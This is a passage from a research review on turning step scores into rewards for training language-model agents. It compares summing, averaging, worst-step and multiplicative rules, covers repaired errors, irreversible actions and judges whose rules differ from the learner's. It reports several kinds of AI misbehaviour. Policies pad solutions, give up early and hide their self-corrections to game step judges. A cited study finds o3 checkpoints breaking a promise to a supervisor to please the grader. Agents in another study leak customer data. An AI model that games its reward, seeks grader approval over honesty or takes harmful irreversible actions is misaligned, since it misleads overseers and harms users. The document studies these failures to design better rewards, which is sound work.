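Developers still add up step rewards for long tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes agent episodes with thousands of intermediate actions, where each action's credit includes the rewards that follow it. The reward for an action combines task performance, speed, and process. The process reward includes penalties for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages. Rewarding speed discourages padding, and penalizing malformed calls gives the agent little reason to make extra calls. Adding up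 such narrow rewards is probably safer than adding up general quality scores.

### Training on the share of correct steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used the averaging rule to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the share of steps that were correct, and a step counted as correct if it matched a calculation in the reference solution. Other runs based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, or on a weighted mixture of the two.

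| Reward | Final answers correct | Valid reasoning | Difference in length from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Share of correct steps | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% share, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 50% share, 50% final answer | 57.4% | not given | not given |
| 10% share, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not given | not given |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

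The model trained on the share of correct steps got the most answers right and had the least valid reasoning. In the paper's measurements, process-only training made steps less valid and moved solutions further from the reference length, although the abstract says the opposite. According to Palandye and colleagues, these solutions were often too long, sometimes repeated steps, and frequently contradicted themselves.

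The reward penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference, but that left room for padding. If the reference has four steps and the model gets three of four right, it earns 0.75. Adding two correct steps raises the share of correct steps to five out of six, or 0.83, without exceeding the limit.

Padding alone doesn't explain everything. This run was supposed to raise the share of correct steps, but the share was 64 per cent, against 77 per cent for the model trained only on final answers. These measurements cover 45 problems, a third of them hard, compared with about 11 per cent in the full test. A language model's judgement of errors on the same problems supports the finding about contradictions. Each reward had only one training run, so another run might change the ranking.

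Mixing in 10 per cent of the final-answer reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and nearly tripled the share of valid solutions. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were so few problems, but it fits the result from *Stop Summation*, where a small number of answer checks kept a reward based on step scores from going wrong.

### When step scores rise and results fall

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested step scores on agents that edit film trailers. Its 797 tasks, made from 49 films, included choosing shots, putting them in order, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. The last of these, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, 87 turns on average. Every method trained the model for 50 updates.

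One language model scored each turn, and a different one helped score the finished work. The credit for turn t was

credit = (outcome compared with the group) + λ · (score of turn t compared with turn t in the group)

where the group consists of other attempts at the same task and λ is the weight on step scores. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, and a third used outcomes alone.

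| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per episode | Tool calls | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, step scores kept rising after update 30 while outcome scores fell. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often, all of which raised its step scores. But in 44 per cent of episodes it ran out of budget before submitting a result.

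The method compares each turn's score with the same turn in other attempts, so an agent doesn't earn more simply by padding an episode with extra turns. The problem is probably that a turn's step score doesn't reflect problems the turn causes later. Another look at the footage may be sensible in itself, and if the agent never finishes, only the outcome term counts against that look. The outcome term is the same for every turn in the episode, so it doesn't penalize unnecessary turns more than useful ones.

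Step scores helped most on Fine Cut, where even the fixed weight beat outcomes alone. A judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as good and 36 per cent as bad, compared with only 9 to 12 per cent bad on the other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that giving every turn the same credit works less well when an episode mixes good and bad turns so heavily. On the other three tasks, reducing the weight gave an average of 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 from outcomes alone.

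The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task would have to watch both scores and adjust the weight when they diverge, which requires a reliable outcome score.

### Learning what the grader wants

Outcome rewards can also teach a policy to pursue the grader's approval instead of the developer's aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies on invented documents that described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs or one that rewards honesty. The model had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents favoured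 finishing and 9 per cent if they favoured honesty, compared with 40 and 24 per cent for an early version. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause, but the experiment doesn't compare it with training on step scores. They reason that tracking the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward, and that reasoning would also apply to a grader of steps.

### Mostly correct or entirely correct

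Even perfect step scores leave the question of what to maximise. Emadi contrasts two objectives for an episode of H steps, each either valid or not. The additive objective is the expected number of valid steps. The multiplicative objective is the probability that every step is valid, which is the worst-step rule for steps that are simply good or bad. If each step is independently valid with probability p, these are

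J_add = H · p and J_mult = p^H

With 100 steps and p = 0.99, the expected number of valid steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are valid is 37 per cent. A mathematical proof fails if any step is invalid, so almost two in three attempts fail.

The two objectives don't conflict in this example, since raising p improves both. They conflict when policies distribute their mistakes differently. Suppose one policy makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step proof, while another writes a flawless proof half the time and makes 20 mistakes the other half. The first averages 99 valid steps but never produces a valid proof, while the second averages 90 and produces a valid proof half the time. A sum or mean therefore gives the first policy a higher average reward, and the worst-step rule gives the second a higher one.

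The multiplicative objective also directs effort towards weak steps. Suppose a chain has ten steps, nine of them valid 99 per cent of the time and one valid only half the time. Making the weak step one percentage point more reliable raises the chance of a flawless chain by about 0.9 points, while the same improvement to a strong step raises it by about 0.5. The additive objective rewards both improvements equally.

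The drawback of the multiplicative rule is a weak learning signal while the policy is still poor. A small improvement in p changes J_add in proportion to H and J_mult in proportion to H · p^(H−1), so the multiplicative signal is p^(H−1) times as strong as the additive one. The table shows this factor for 100 steps and how often a group of eight attempts contains no flawless chain.

| Reliability of each step | Flawless chains | Signal relative to additive | Groups of eight with none flawless |
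|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.006 | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.37 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.91 | almost never |

A developer could compensate for a small signal by making larger updates, but not for the lack of flawless chains to learn from. (This is a separate problem from the loss of information over many stages described in the previous section, and it occurs even when every step has a correct label.)

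Emadi proposes a curriculum that starts with the additive objective and moves gradually to the multiplicative one:

J_λ = (1 − λ) · J_add + λ · J_mult

Training starts with λ near 0, when the policy makes many mistakes, and raises it towards 1 as steps become reliable. Holding λ at or below 1 − c keeps at least a fraction c of the additive objective's signal. For example, λ can rise to 0.8 and still keep at least a fifth of the signal. This result assumes that the two objectives don't pull the policy in opposing directions. That assumption can fail in the conflict just described, where the average may have to fall before the policy produces more flawless proofs.

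PURE avoids much of the weak-signal problem because it scores steps on a scale. If the worst step in a failed solution improves from −0.7 to −0.5, the minimum score rises even though the solution still fails. A strict pass-or-fail reward would give the policy no credit for that improvement.

### Choosing among finished answers

The choice of rule matters much less when a developer uses the rule only to pick the best of several finished answers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of combining step scores on questions from 14 fields, including law, medicine and engineering. Five language models each wrote 16 answers per question, and a process reward model chose one. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was right.

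| Model writing the answers | One answer, no choice | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 |

The widest gap in any row is 2.5 points, and Lee and colleagues call the differences marginal. The mean came last for four of the five models, which fits the idea that averaging lets good steps hide a bad one, but the effect is small. Switching to an outcome reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging the whole answer helped more, gaining 2 to 5 points over the minimum.

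The gaps are probably small because the model writing the answers doesn't respond to the choice. It pads an answer or skips the solution as often as it would have anyway, and the scorer has only 16 candidates in which to find such a flaw. In training, the policy produces more of whatever scored well, so a flaw that is rare at first can dominate after a few dozen updates.

Long answers are harder to score with any rule that multiplies step scores. Lee and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the squared error in the logarithm of the product grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If each step score is off by about 10 per cent in a random direction, the product over 100 steps is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. A model that gives the whole answer a single score doesn't accumulate errors in this way.

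These experiments compare the minimum with the mean, while *Stop Summation* compares it with the sum. Even so, a developer who picks a training rule by testing it on finished answers would see differences of a point or two and could easily miss a failure like the collapse at update 25.

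## Repaired mistakes, irreversible actions and long episodes

The main objection to the worst-step rule is that an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. In one recorded episode, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's website to resume the search. The mistake wasted a few steps and did no other harm, but a strict worst-step rule would still fail the episode.

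*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from a collection of 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent episodes. Agents repaired 54.8 per cent of their errors on a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks and 32.8 per cent on a benchmark of website tasks, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 per cent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 per cent, so repair may be even more common among current agents.

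Agents completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0 per cent of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6 per cent of those in which they repaired none. Errors are probably less damaging and easier to repair in easier tasks, so these figures don't show how much the repairs helped. But many episodes succeed after a mistake, and the worst-step rule would mark all of them as failures.

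Models that reason in text, without feedback from an environment, seem to repair fewer mistakes than their wording suggests. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), when reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they mostly confirm it. *FoE* (2026) finds that once a model goes beyond its first solution, refusal to correct and "fake correction" dominate over true correction. One possible reason is that a mistake in algebra is easier to overlook than a screenshot of the wrong page.

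### How step scorers treat a repair

Lee and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also compared four types of reward model. Outcome and process reward models can each be discriminative, which means they output a number directly, or generative, which means they write a critique before giving a verdict. On mathematics, the discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model, as in earlier work. On questions from 14 fields, the two discriminative models performed about equally well, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best.

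Lee and colleagues trace part of this reversal to repaired mistakes. Developers usually train process models on the assumption that every step after the first error is also wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3 per cent of solutions contain an error but reach the right answer. Process models were particularly poor at recognising these solutions as correct. Larger process models did worse than smaller ones, while larger outcome models did better. The outcome models' performance dropped when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so these models weren't just recognising right answers.

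But this test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. The 15.3 per cent therefore also includes solutions that contain an uncorrected error and reach the right answer by luck, which a process model should reject. ProcessBench marks only the first error, so it doesn't show how many of these solutions contain a real repair.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, ran a cleaner test by comparing error-free solutions with solutions in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. All the solutions reached the right answer. The table shows how often three process reward models accepted each kind as correct.

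| Process reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the scorer.

### Errors that accumulate with length

Long episodes cause trouble even when nothing needs repairing. As the previous section mentioned, errors accumulate when a process model multiplies its step scores. For a solution of T steps, let Δ be the error in the logarithm of the product. The bound that Lee and colleagues prove is

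E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

where σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. The proof assumes that errors on steps more than k apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel out. The bound grows with T only if σ² is greater than 2kρ. A generative process model that samples a single critique adds more variance at every step. For outcome models, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit that doesn't contain T.

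The contrast between the theorems is weaker evidence than it seems. The theorem for outcome models assumes that the variance of their error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length, which is most of its conclusion. The analysis also assumes that a correct final step implies correct earlier steps, so it covers noisy scoring but not repaired mistakes. It also analyzes the product of the step scores, while the experiments mainly used the minimum, which length affects less. If flawless steps score 0.9 on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score averages about 0.71 over 20 steps and 0.65 over 100.

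The measurements are also mixed. Across the 14 fields, the generative process model's gain over a majority vote fell as solutions got longer, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was only −0.06 for the discriminative process model. The two outcome models had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, which could easily be chance with 14 data points. The generative process model was also at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues discarded training critiques that disagreed with the known labels, which removed many long solutions from its training data.

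A judge that marks each step as good or bad has a simpler problem with length, which came up in the section on averages: under the worst-step rule, a single false alarm fails a flawless episode. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of good steps, independently of one another, the share of flawless n-step episodes that fail is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Good steps wrongly flagged | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
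|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost all |

To fail no more than 5 per cent of flawless 100-step episodes, the judge must raise a false alarm on at most about one step in 2,000. Today's scorers probably raise them far more often. The softmax-pooling scorer that Jia and colleagues trained from verdicts with a 7-billion-parameter model passed 84.6 per cent of the flawless solutions on Omni-MATH. If those solutions had about ten steps each, the same false-alarm rate per step would pass only 19 per cent of flawless 100-step episodes.

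In practice, false alarms often cluster. A judge that wrongly flags a particular habit will do so repeatedly in some episodes and not at all in others, so fewer flawless episodes fail than the formula predicts.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking the judge several times. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a language model check each step of mathematics solutions 16 times and took the majority verdict. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, a single check matched their labels 76 per cent of the time and the majority verdict did so 89 per cent of the time. If the 16 checks had made independent errors at the same rate, the majority would have been wrong on only about 1 per cent of steps.

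### What a policy might learn from this

As the previous section explained, the worst-step rule already gives a policy a reason to leave out useful steps, and false alarms strengthen that reason. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, ten extra flawless steps reduce an episode's chance of passing by about a tenth. If those steps are tests that uncover a mistake, fixing it earns nothing, because the mistake has already set the lowest score. A policy would therefore probably learn to take fewer steps.

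The agent might also learn to correct itself less openly. Suppose the judge detects 60 per cent of the mistakes that the agent does not mention, but 95 per cent of those that the agent points out and fixes. Pointing out a mistake then lowers the chance of passing from 40 to 5 per cent, so training would favour leaving it unmentioned.

These are inferences from the arithmetic, and the closest experiments tested something slightly different. Cheng and colleagues saw solutions shrink to a single step, but the cause was a baseline that penalised extra steps. The "Thank you" answers in their minimum-rule runs are closer to the prediction, but those runs used mathematics problems, not agents. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an explicit penalty per step can make a model stop before solving the problem. None of these studies measured how often a policy corrected itself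 before and after training on its worst step.

### Scores that can recover

One reply to the objection is to let a later step restore the score. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the reasoning after each step as being in one of two hidden states: valid, or containing an unresolved error. For each step t, their model estimates a break probability αₜ, that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and a repair probability βₜ, that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

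gₜ = gₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) · βₜ

with g₀ = 1. This is the first entry of a two-state transition calculation, whose matrix has the rows (1 − αₜ, αₜ) and (βₜ, 1 − βₜ).

Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 2 and fixes it in step 3.

| Step | α | β | Validity | Validity if repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
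| 3 (repair) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

If every β is zero, the formula becomes the product of the terms 1 − αₜ, so the product rule is the special case in which nothing can be repaired. With a break probability of 1 per cent at every step and no repair, validity falls to 37 per cent after 100 steps. With the same break probability and a repair probability of 10 per cent, it levels off at 91 per cent.

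Examples of repair to learn from are hard to find. The people who labelled PRM800K stopped at the first error, so Gan and colleagues added three solutions labelled only by outcome for every one with step labels. If a solution seems to go wrong but the final answer is right, training raises the repair probabilities of later steps. A lucky answer would have the same effect, so the researchers used outcome data filtered by a language model to reduce this risk.

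Setting every repair probability to zero lowered the scores in all four of their tests:

| Test | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished answers | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Guiding a search step by step | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 63.2 |

In reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues used step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. The resulting policy averaged 65.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for training on outcomes alone. That lead comes entirely from AIME, a set of competition problems, where the policy scored 38.9 compared with 23.3 for outcome-only training. On the other five, it averaged 70.7 compared with 70.9. The case for modelling repair is therefore stronger for search than for training.

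Jia and colleagues suggest redefining correctness instead. They treat reasoning as a graph, with a point for each premise or conclusion and arrows showing what follows from what. Retracting a conclusion deletes its point and arrows. The scorer then judges only the remaining reasoning, rewritten as an ordinary solution without the detour. A step counts as a repair if the estimated chance of an error falls after it. This keeps the worst-step rule but applies it only to claims the model still relies on. They present this as a conceptual extension and don't test it. It would also need a reliable way to tell which claims the model has dropped, and fake corrections would make that harder.

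Yang and colleagues change the labels so that a step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while one that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach counts as right. They had a language model label 1.7 million examples this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on them. It reached an F1 of 0.83 on single steps, compared with 0.77 for the best other scorer.

### Actions that nobody can take back

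All these replies depend on the assumption that a correction removes the error. This is true of a line of algebra, but an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can't undo the disclosure by apologising. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer before anything outside the conversation changes, whereas an agent's wrong action may already have changed something permanently. An early irreversible action can also limit which corrections are possible later.

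This motivated *AgentProcessBench*, a benchmark by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) that tests how well language models judge the steps of tool-using agents. It contains 1,000 episodes from five models, with human labels for 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. A step that identifies and corrects an earlier error gets +1. Two annotators labelled each episode independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps.

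| Source of tasks | Wrong steps in failed episodes | Wrong steps in successful episodes | Steps per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 64.6% | 14.0% | 2.7 |
| GAIA (research with web tools) | 62.6% | 12.4% | 4.0 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 31.9% | 3.8% | 11.5 |
| τ² (customer service) | 48.0% | 8.0% | 12.6 |

A successful customer-service episode therefore contains about one wrong step on average. The labels don't show which of these steps did lasting damage, since −1 covers a misread search result as well as a deleted file. Fan and colleagues write that mistakes with tools often have irreversible effects, but they don't measure how often. Duan and colleagues' repair rates suggest that many agent errors are recoverable, at least on test benchmarks. The objection to the worst-step rule applies except when an error is irrecoverable.

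Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges, and a version of Gemini 3 Flash did best. It matched the human labels on 81.6 per cent of steps, and in 65.8 per cent of episodes it correctly identified the first error or found that there was none. In a closer analysis of two judges' mistakes, both labelled too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral ones. A judge biased towards labelling steps correct would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

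The benchmark also gives some evidence for the guess about shorter episodes. Qwen3-4B, the agent with the lowest success rate, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it often gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more errors. It wasn't trained on these step labels, but a policy rewarded for its share of correct steps could also score well by giving up early.

### Separating recoverable from irreversible errors

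Planning research has long treated reversibility as a property of actions. In the classical definition, which *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that preceded it. Later work treated reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, and the table adds an example of each.

| Class | Example | Cost of undoing a mistake |
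|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | None |
| Exactly reversible | Renaming a file | Usually small |
| Can be compensated for | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | Unavoidable |
| Cannot be compensated for | Sending a secret to a stranger | The damage stays |

Whether a mistake is recoverable depends partly on the environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of an agent's context and its controlled environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier state and try again. Such a checkpoint lets the agent recover a deleted file, but it can't undo an email that has left the controlled environment.

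These differences suggest a mixed rule, in which an irreversible error fails the episode but the agent can make up for any other error. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) implements part of this rule. An episode with the right final answer earns the full reward, whatever mistakes the model made and repaired on the way. If the answer is wrong, a process model locates the first error, and the correct steps before it earn a smaller reward. Liu and colleagues report better results on mathematics than with outcomes alone. For an agent, though, this method would give full reward to an episode that passed its final test after the agent had deleted the only backup.

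Adding a veto fixes that. Let hᵢ be 1 if step i causes serious harm that nobody can undo, and 0 otherwise, and let R be the score for everything else, such as the final result or the average step quality. Then

V = R · min(1 − h₁, 1 − h₂, …, 1 − hₙ)

In the first section's example, agent A deletes the backup and scores 0 whichever R the developer chooses. If R is average quality, the mediocre agent B scores 0.8 and the careful agent C scores 0.9. If R is the final result, B scores 1 and C scores 0, because an outside server made C's task fail. The veto penalizes the destructive action, but it doesn't correct the other faults of the rule used for R.

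The veto also makes false alarms less of a problem. If only five of an episode's 100 steps could do irreversible harm, the judge has to apply the veto test only to those five. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, about 5 per cent of flawless episodes would fail, compared with 63 per cent if all 100 steps were tested. The policy can run extra tests and correct itself openly without risking the veto, although R may still discourage extra steps if it is an average.

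Compensable errors fall between the two cases. A developer could subtract the cost of compensation from R, so that a cancelled booking lowers R by an amount that reflects how much the fee matters to the customer. Otherwise, training does little to discourage mistakes that the agent can repair at someone else's expense.

The hard part is deciding which steps can do irreversible harm. Tools that send messages or transfer money are obvious candidates. For others, it depends on what happened earlier. Deleting a file or its backup is recoverable while the other copy exists, so only the second deletion is irreversible. Both deletions may use the same command, so a judge that evaluates each command in isolation can't tell them apart.

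## When verdicts follow a different rule from the one the learner assumes

A developer can choose how to turn step scores into a reward, but has less control over how a judge reaches a verdict. A person who watches a whole episode and gives it 0.7 may have averaged the steps, marked the episode down for its worst step, or looked mainly at the result. A learner that assumes the wrong rule still produces a score for every step, and a developer can't detect the error from those scores alone.

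### Three judges and three learners

Suppose every episode has ten steps. A good step scores 1, a clumsy step scores 0.5, and a catastrophic step, in which the agent deletes the only backup, scores 0. Each step is independently good 90 per cent of the time, clumsy 9 per cent and catastrophic 1 per cent. One judge gives each episode its lowest step score, a second gives it the mean step score, and a third passes or fails it on the final result. Each clumsy step has a 20 per cent chance of spoiling the final result, but deleting the backup never does, because the third judge doesn't check backups.

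The learners can recognise the three kinds of step and have unlimited episodes, but they must infer the scores from the verdicts. One assumes the worst-step rule and another the averaging rule, and both choose the scores that fit the verdicts with the smallest squared error. The third assumes the outcome-only rule, which has no step scores, so it scores each kind of step as the average verdict across episodes in which a given step is of that kind. Each cell lists the resulting scores for good, clumsy and catastrophic steps, in that order.

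| Judge's rule | Learner assumes worst step | Learner assumes average | Learner assumes outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst step | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.87 / −1.07 / −5.64 | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0 |
| Average | 1 / 0.93 / 0.85 | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Outcome only | 1 / 0.73 / 1 | 0.99 / −0.71 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.68 / 0.85 |

The learner's estimates are most extreme when it treats worst-step verdicts as averages. The average verdict is 0.63, but it falls to 0 whenever the agent deletes the backup. Because the learner assumes that each step carries only a tenth of the weight, it multiplies this drop by ten and places the deletion about 6.27 below the average, at −5.64. A clumsy step lowers the expected verdict from 0.63 to 0.46, so the learner places it about 1.7 below the average, at −1.07.

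This mistake is in the safe direction, since the deletion still ranks last by a wide margin. But many scorers can output only numbers between 0 and 1. The best fit is then 0.71 for a good step and 0 for the other two, so the scorer rates deleting the backup no worse than a clumsy step.

The fitted scores also depend on how the agent behaves. If it improves until only 1 per cent of its steps are clumsy, with deletions still at 1 per cent, the averaging learner's score for a clumsy step drops from −1.07 to −3.18, although the judge treats clumsiness as before. A learner with the right rule would keep the score at 0.5. A developer who has labels for a few steps can spot the mismatch. For episodes with no deletions and zero, one, two or three clumsy steps, the averaging learner predicts verdicts of 0.87, 0.67, 0.48 and 0.28, while the judge gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

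A learner that assumes the verdict is the worst step's score, when it is actually the average, makes the opposite mistake. An episode with a deletion still averages about 0.85, because its other steps are mostly good. The learner treats 0.85 as the lowest step score and assigns it to the deletion. It assigns 0.93 to clumsy steps in the same way, so the gap between a clumsy step and a deletion shrinks from 0.5 to 0.07.

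When the judge checks only the result, the worst-step learner treats every pass as evidence that all ten steps were good. Episodes in which a given step is the deletion pass 85 per cent of the time. All the failures come from episodes with clumsy steps, so the best fit gives the deletion the maximum score of 1. Clumsy steps get 0.73, the share of episodes containing one that still pass. An agent rewarded with these scores would lose more reward for a clumsy edit than for destroying the backup.

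No choice of learner fixes that last problem, because the verdicts contain no information about backups, so all three learners score the deletion exactly like a good step. Correct answers reached by faulty steps cause the same problem in mathematics. With the other two judges, every learner ranks the deletion last. For rare disasters, then, what the judge looks at matters more than what the learner assumes, at least with unlimited data. With a limited number of episodes, noise could easily hide a gap of 0.05 or 0.07.

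### Verdicts that depend on earlier steps

In all nine combinations, a step has the same quality wherever it occurs. Early and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, the judge carries a hidden state h through the episode, and the verdict is

V = Σₖ r(xₖ, aₖ, hₖ₊₁), with hₖ₊₁ = δ(hₖ, xₖ, aₖ)

where xₖ is the situation at step k, aₖ is the action, r is the step reward and δ is the rule that updates the hidden state. The hidden state could be a fact about the environment that the learner can't see, or something in the judge's mind, such as a mood that earlier events have soured. In the terms of multiple instance learning, the instances in a bag now have an order and affect one another.

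The researchers built five tasks around this idea. In four of them, an agent moves around a flat area for 100 steps and the learner sees only its position:

- **Timer:** the treasure zone costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and earns one per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone drifts from side to side.
- **Key:** the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key.
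- **Charger:** the longer the agent spends in a charging zone, the more the treasure is worth.

The fifth task is a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which the craft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover.

The baseline follows the field's standard assumption, scoring each step from the situation and action alone and adding up the scores. The other three models use an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. These are the mean squared errors on the Key task.

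| Model | Error in episode score | Error in step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, adds up step rewards | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the episode score directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| As above, and also scores each step's own features | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The baseline correctly assumed that verdicts were sums of step rewards. It failed because standing in the treasure zone earns a reward only with the key, and no single score fits both cases. The second model predicted episode scores best but was hardly better than the baseline at predicting step rewards. It infers each step reward afterwards from the change in its predicted episode score, rather than learning step rewards directly.

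On Lunar Lander, only agents trained with the last model reliably learned to take off again and hover. That model also worked well when some episode scores were wrong. On almost every measure for the four simpler tasks, Early and colleagues had to shuffle at least 30 per cent of the scores before it did as badly as the baseline did with correct scores.

A program supplied these verdicts, so the experiment shows that a learner can recover a history-dependent rule but doesn't show that people use one. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough to describe the hidden state, and they gave the memory that size. Nobody knows how many numbers a human judge's memory would need.

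They mention psychological reasons to expect such dependence, including the peak-end rule, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A judge who averaged the worst step and the last step would give an otherwise flawless episode 0.5 if it had a deletion in the middle and 0 if the deletion came last. Credit for repairing a mistake also depends on earlier steps, because a repair has value only if something was broken.

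### Safe steps that add up to harm

Sometimes no step looks wrong in isolation. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends the summary, along with the raw customer data, through an external email service. A judge who looks at each action separately could reasonably give every step 1. The minimum and mean are then both 1, and the task passes because the team received its summary, so all three rules give the top mark to an episode that leaked customer data.

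Inferring step scores from verdicts also fails. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file in half of its episodes and, independently, sends an external email in half. The verdict is 0 only when it does both, which counts as a leak. The worst-step learner fits the verdicts best by scoring one of these actions 0.5 and the other 1, and either choice fits equally well. It then predicts 0.5 for the leak and also for a harmless episode that contains only the lower-scored action. The averaging learner lowers the scores of both actions equally. Its best fit predicts 0.75 for an episode with only one of the two actions, where the verdict is 1, and 0.25 for the leak, where the verdict is 0. Training on its scores would discourage harmless reading and harmless emails, and would still give the leak partial credit.

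A scorer that sees the whole episode so far can avoid this, as explained in the section on failed verdicts. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor uses a compact version of this idea. It keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A violation occurs when the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The record serves the same purpose as the hidden state in the treasure tasks, but the researchers wrote its update rule by hand.

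They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 episodes, which averaged 8.3 steps.

| Type of task | Episodes | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

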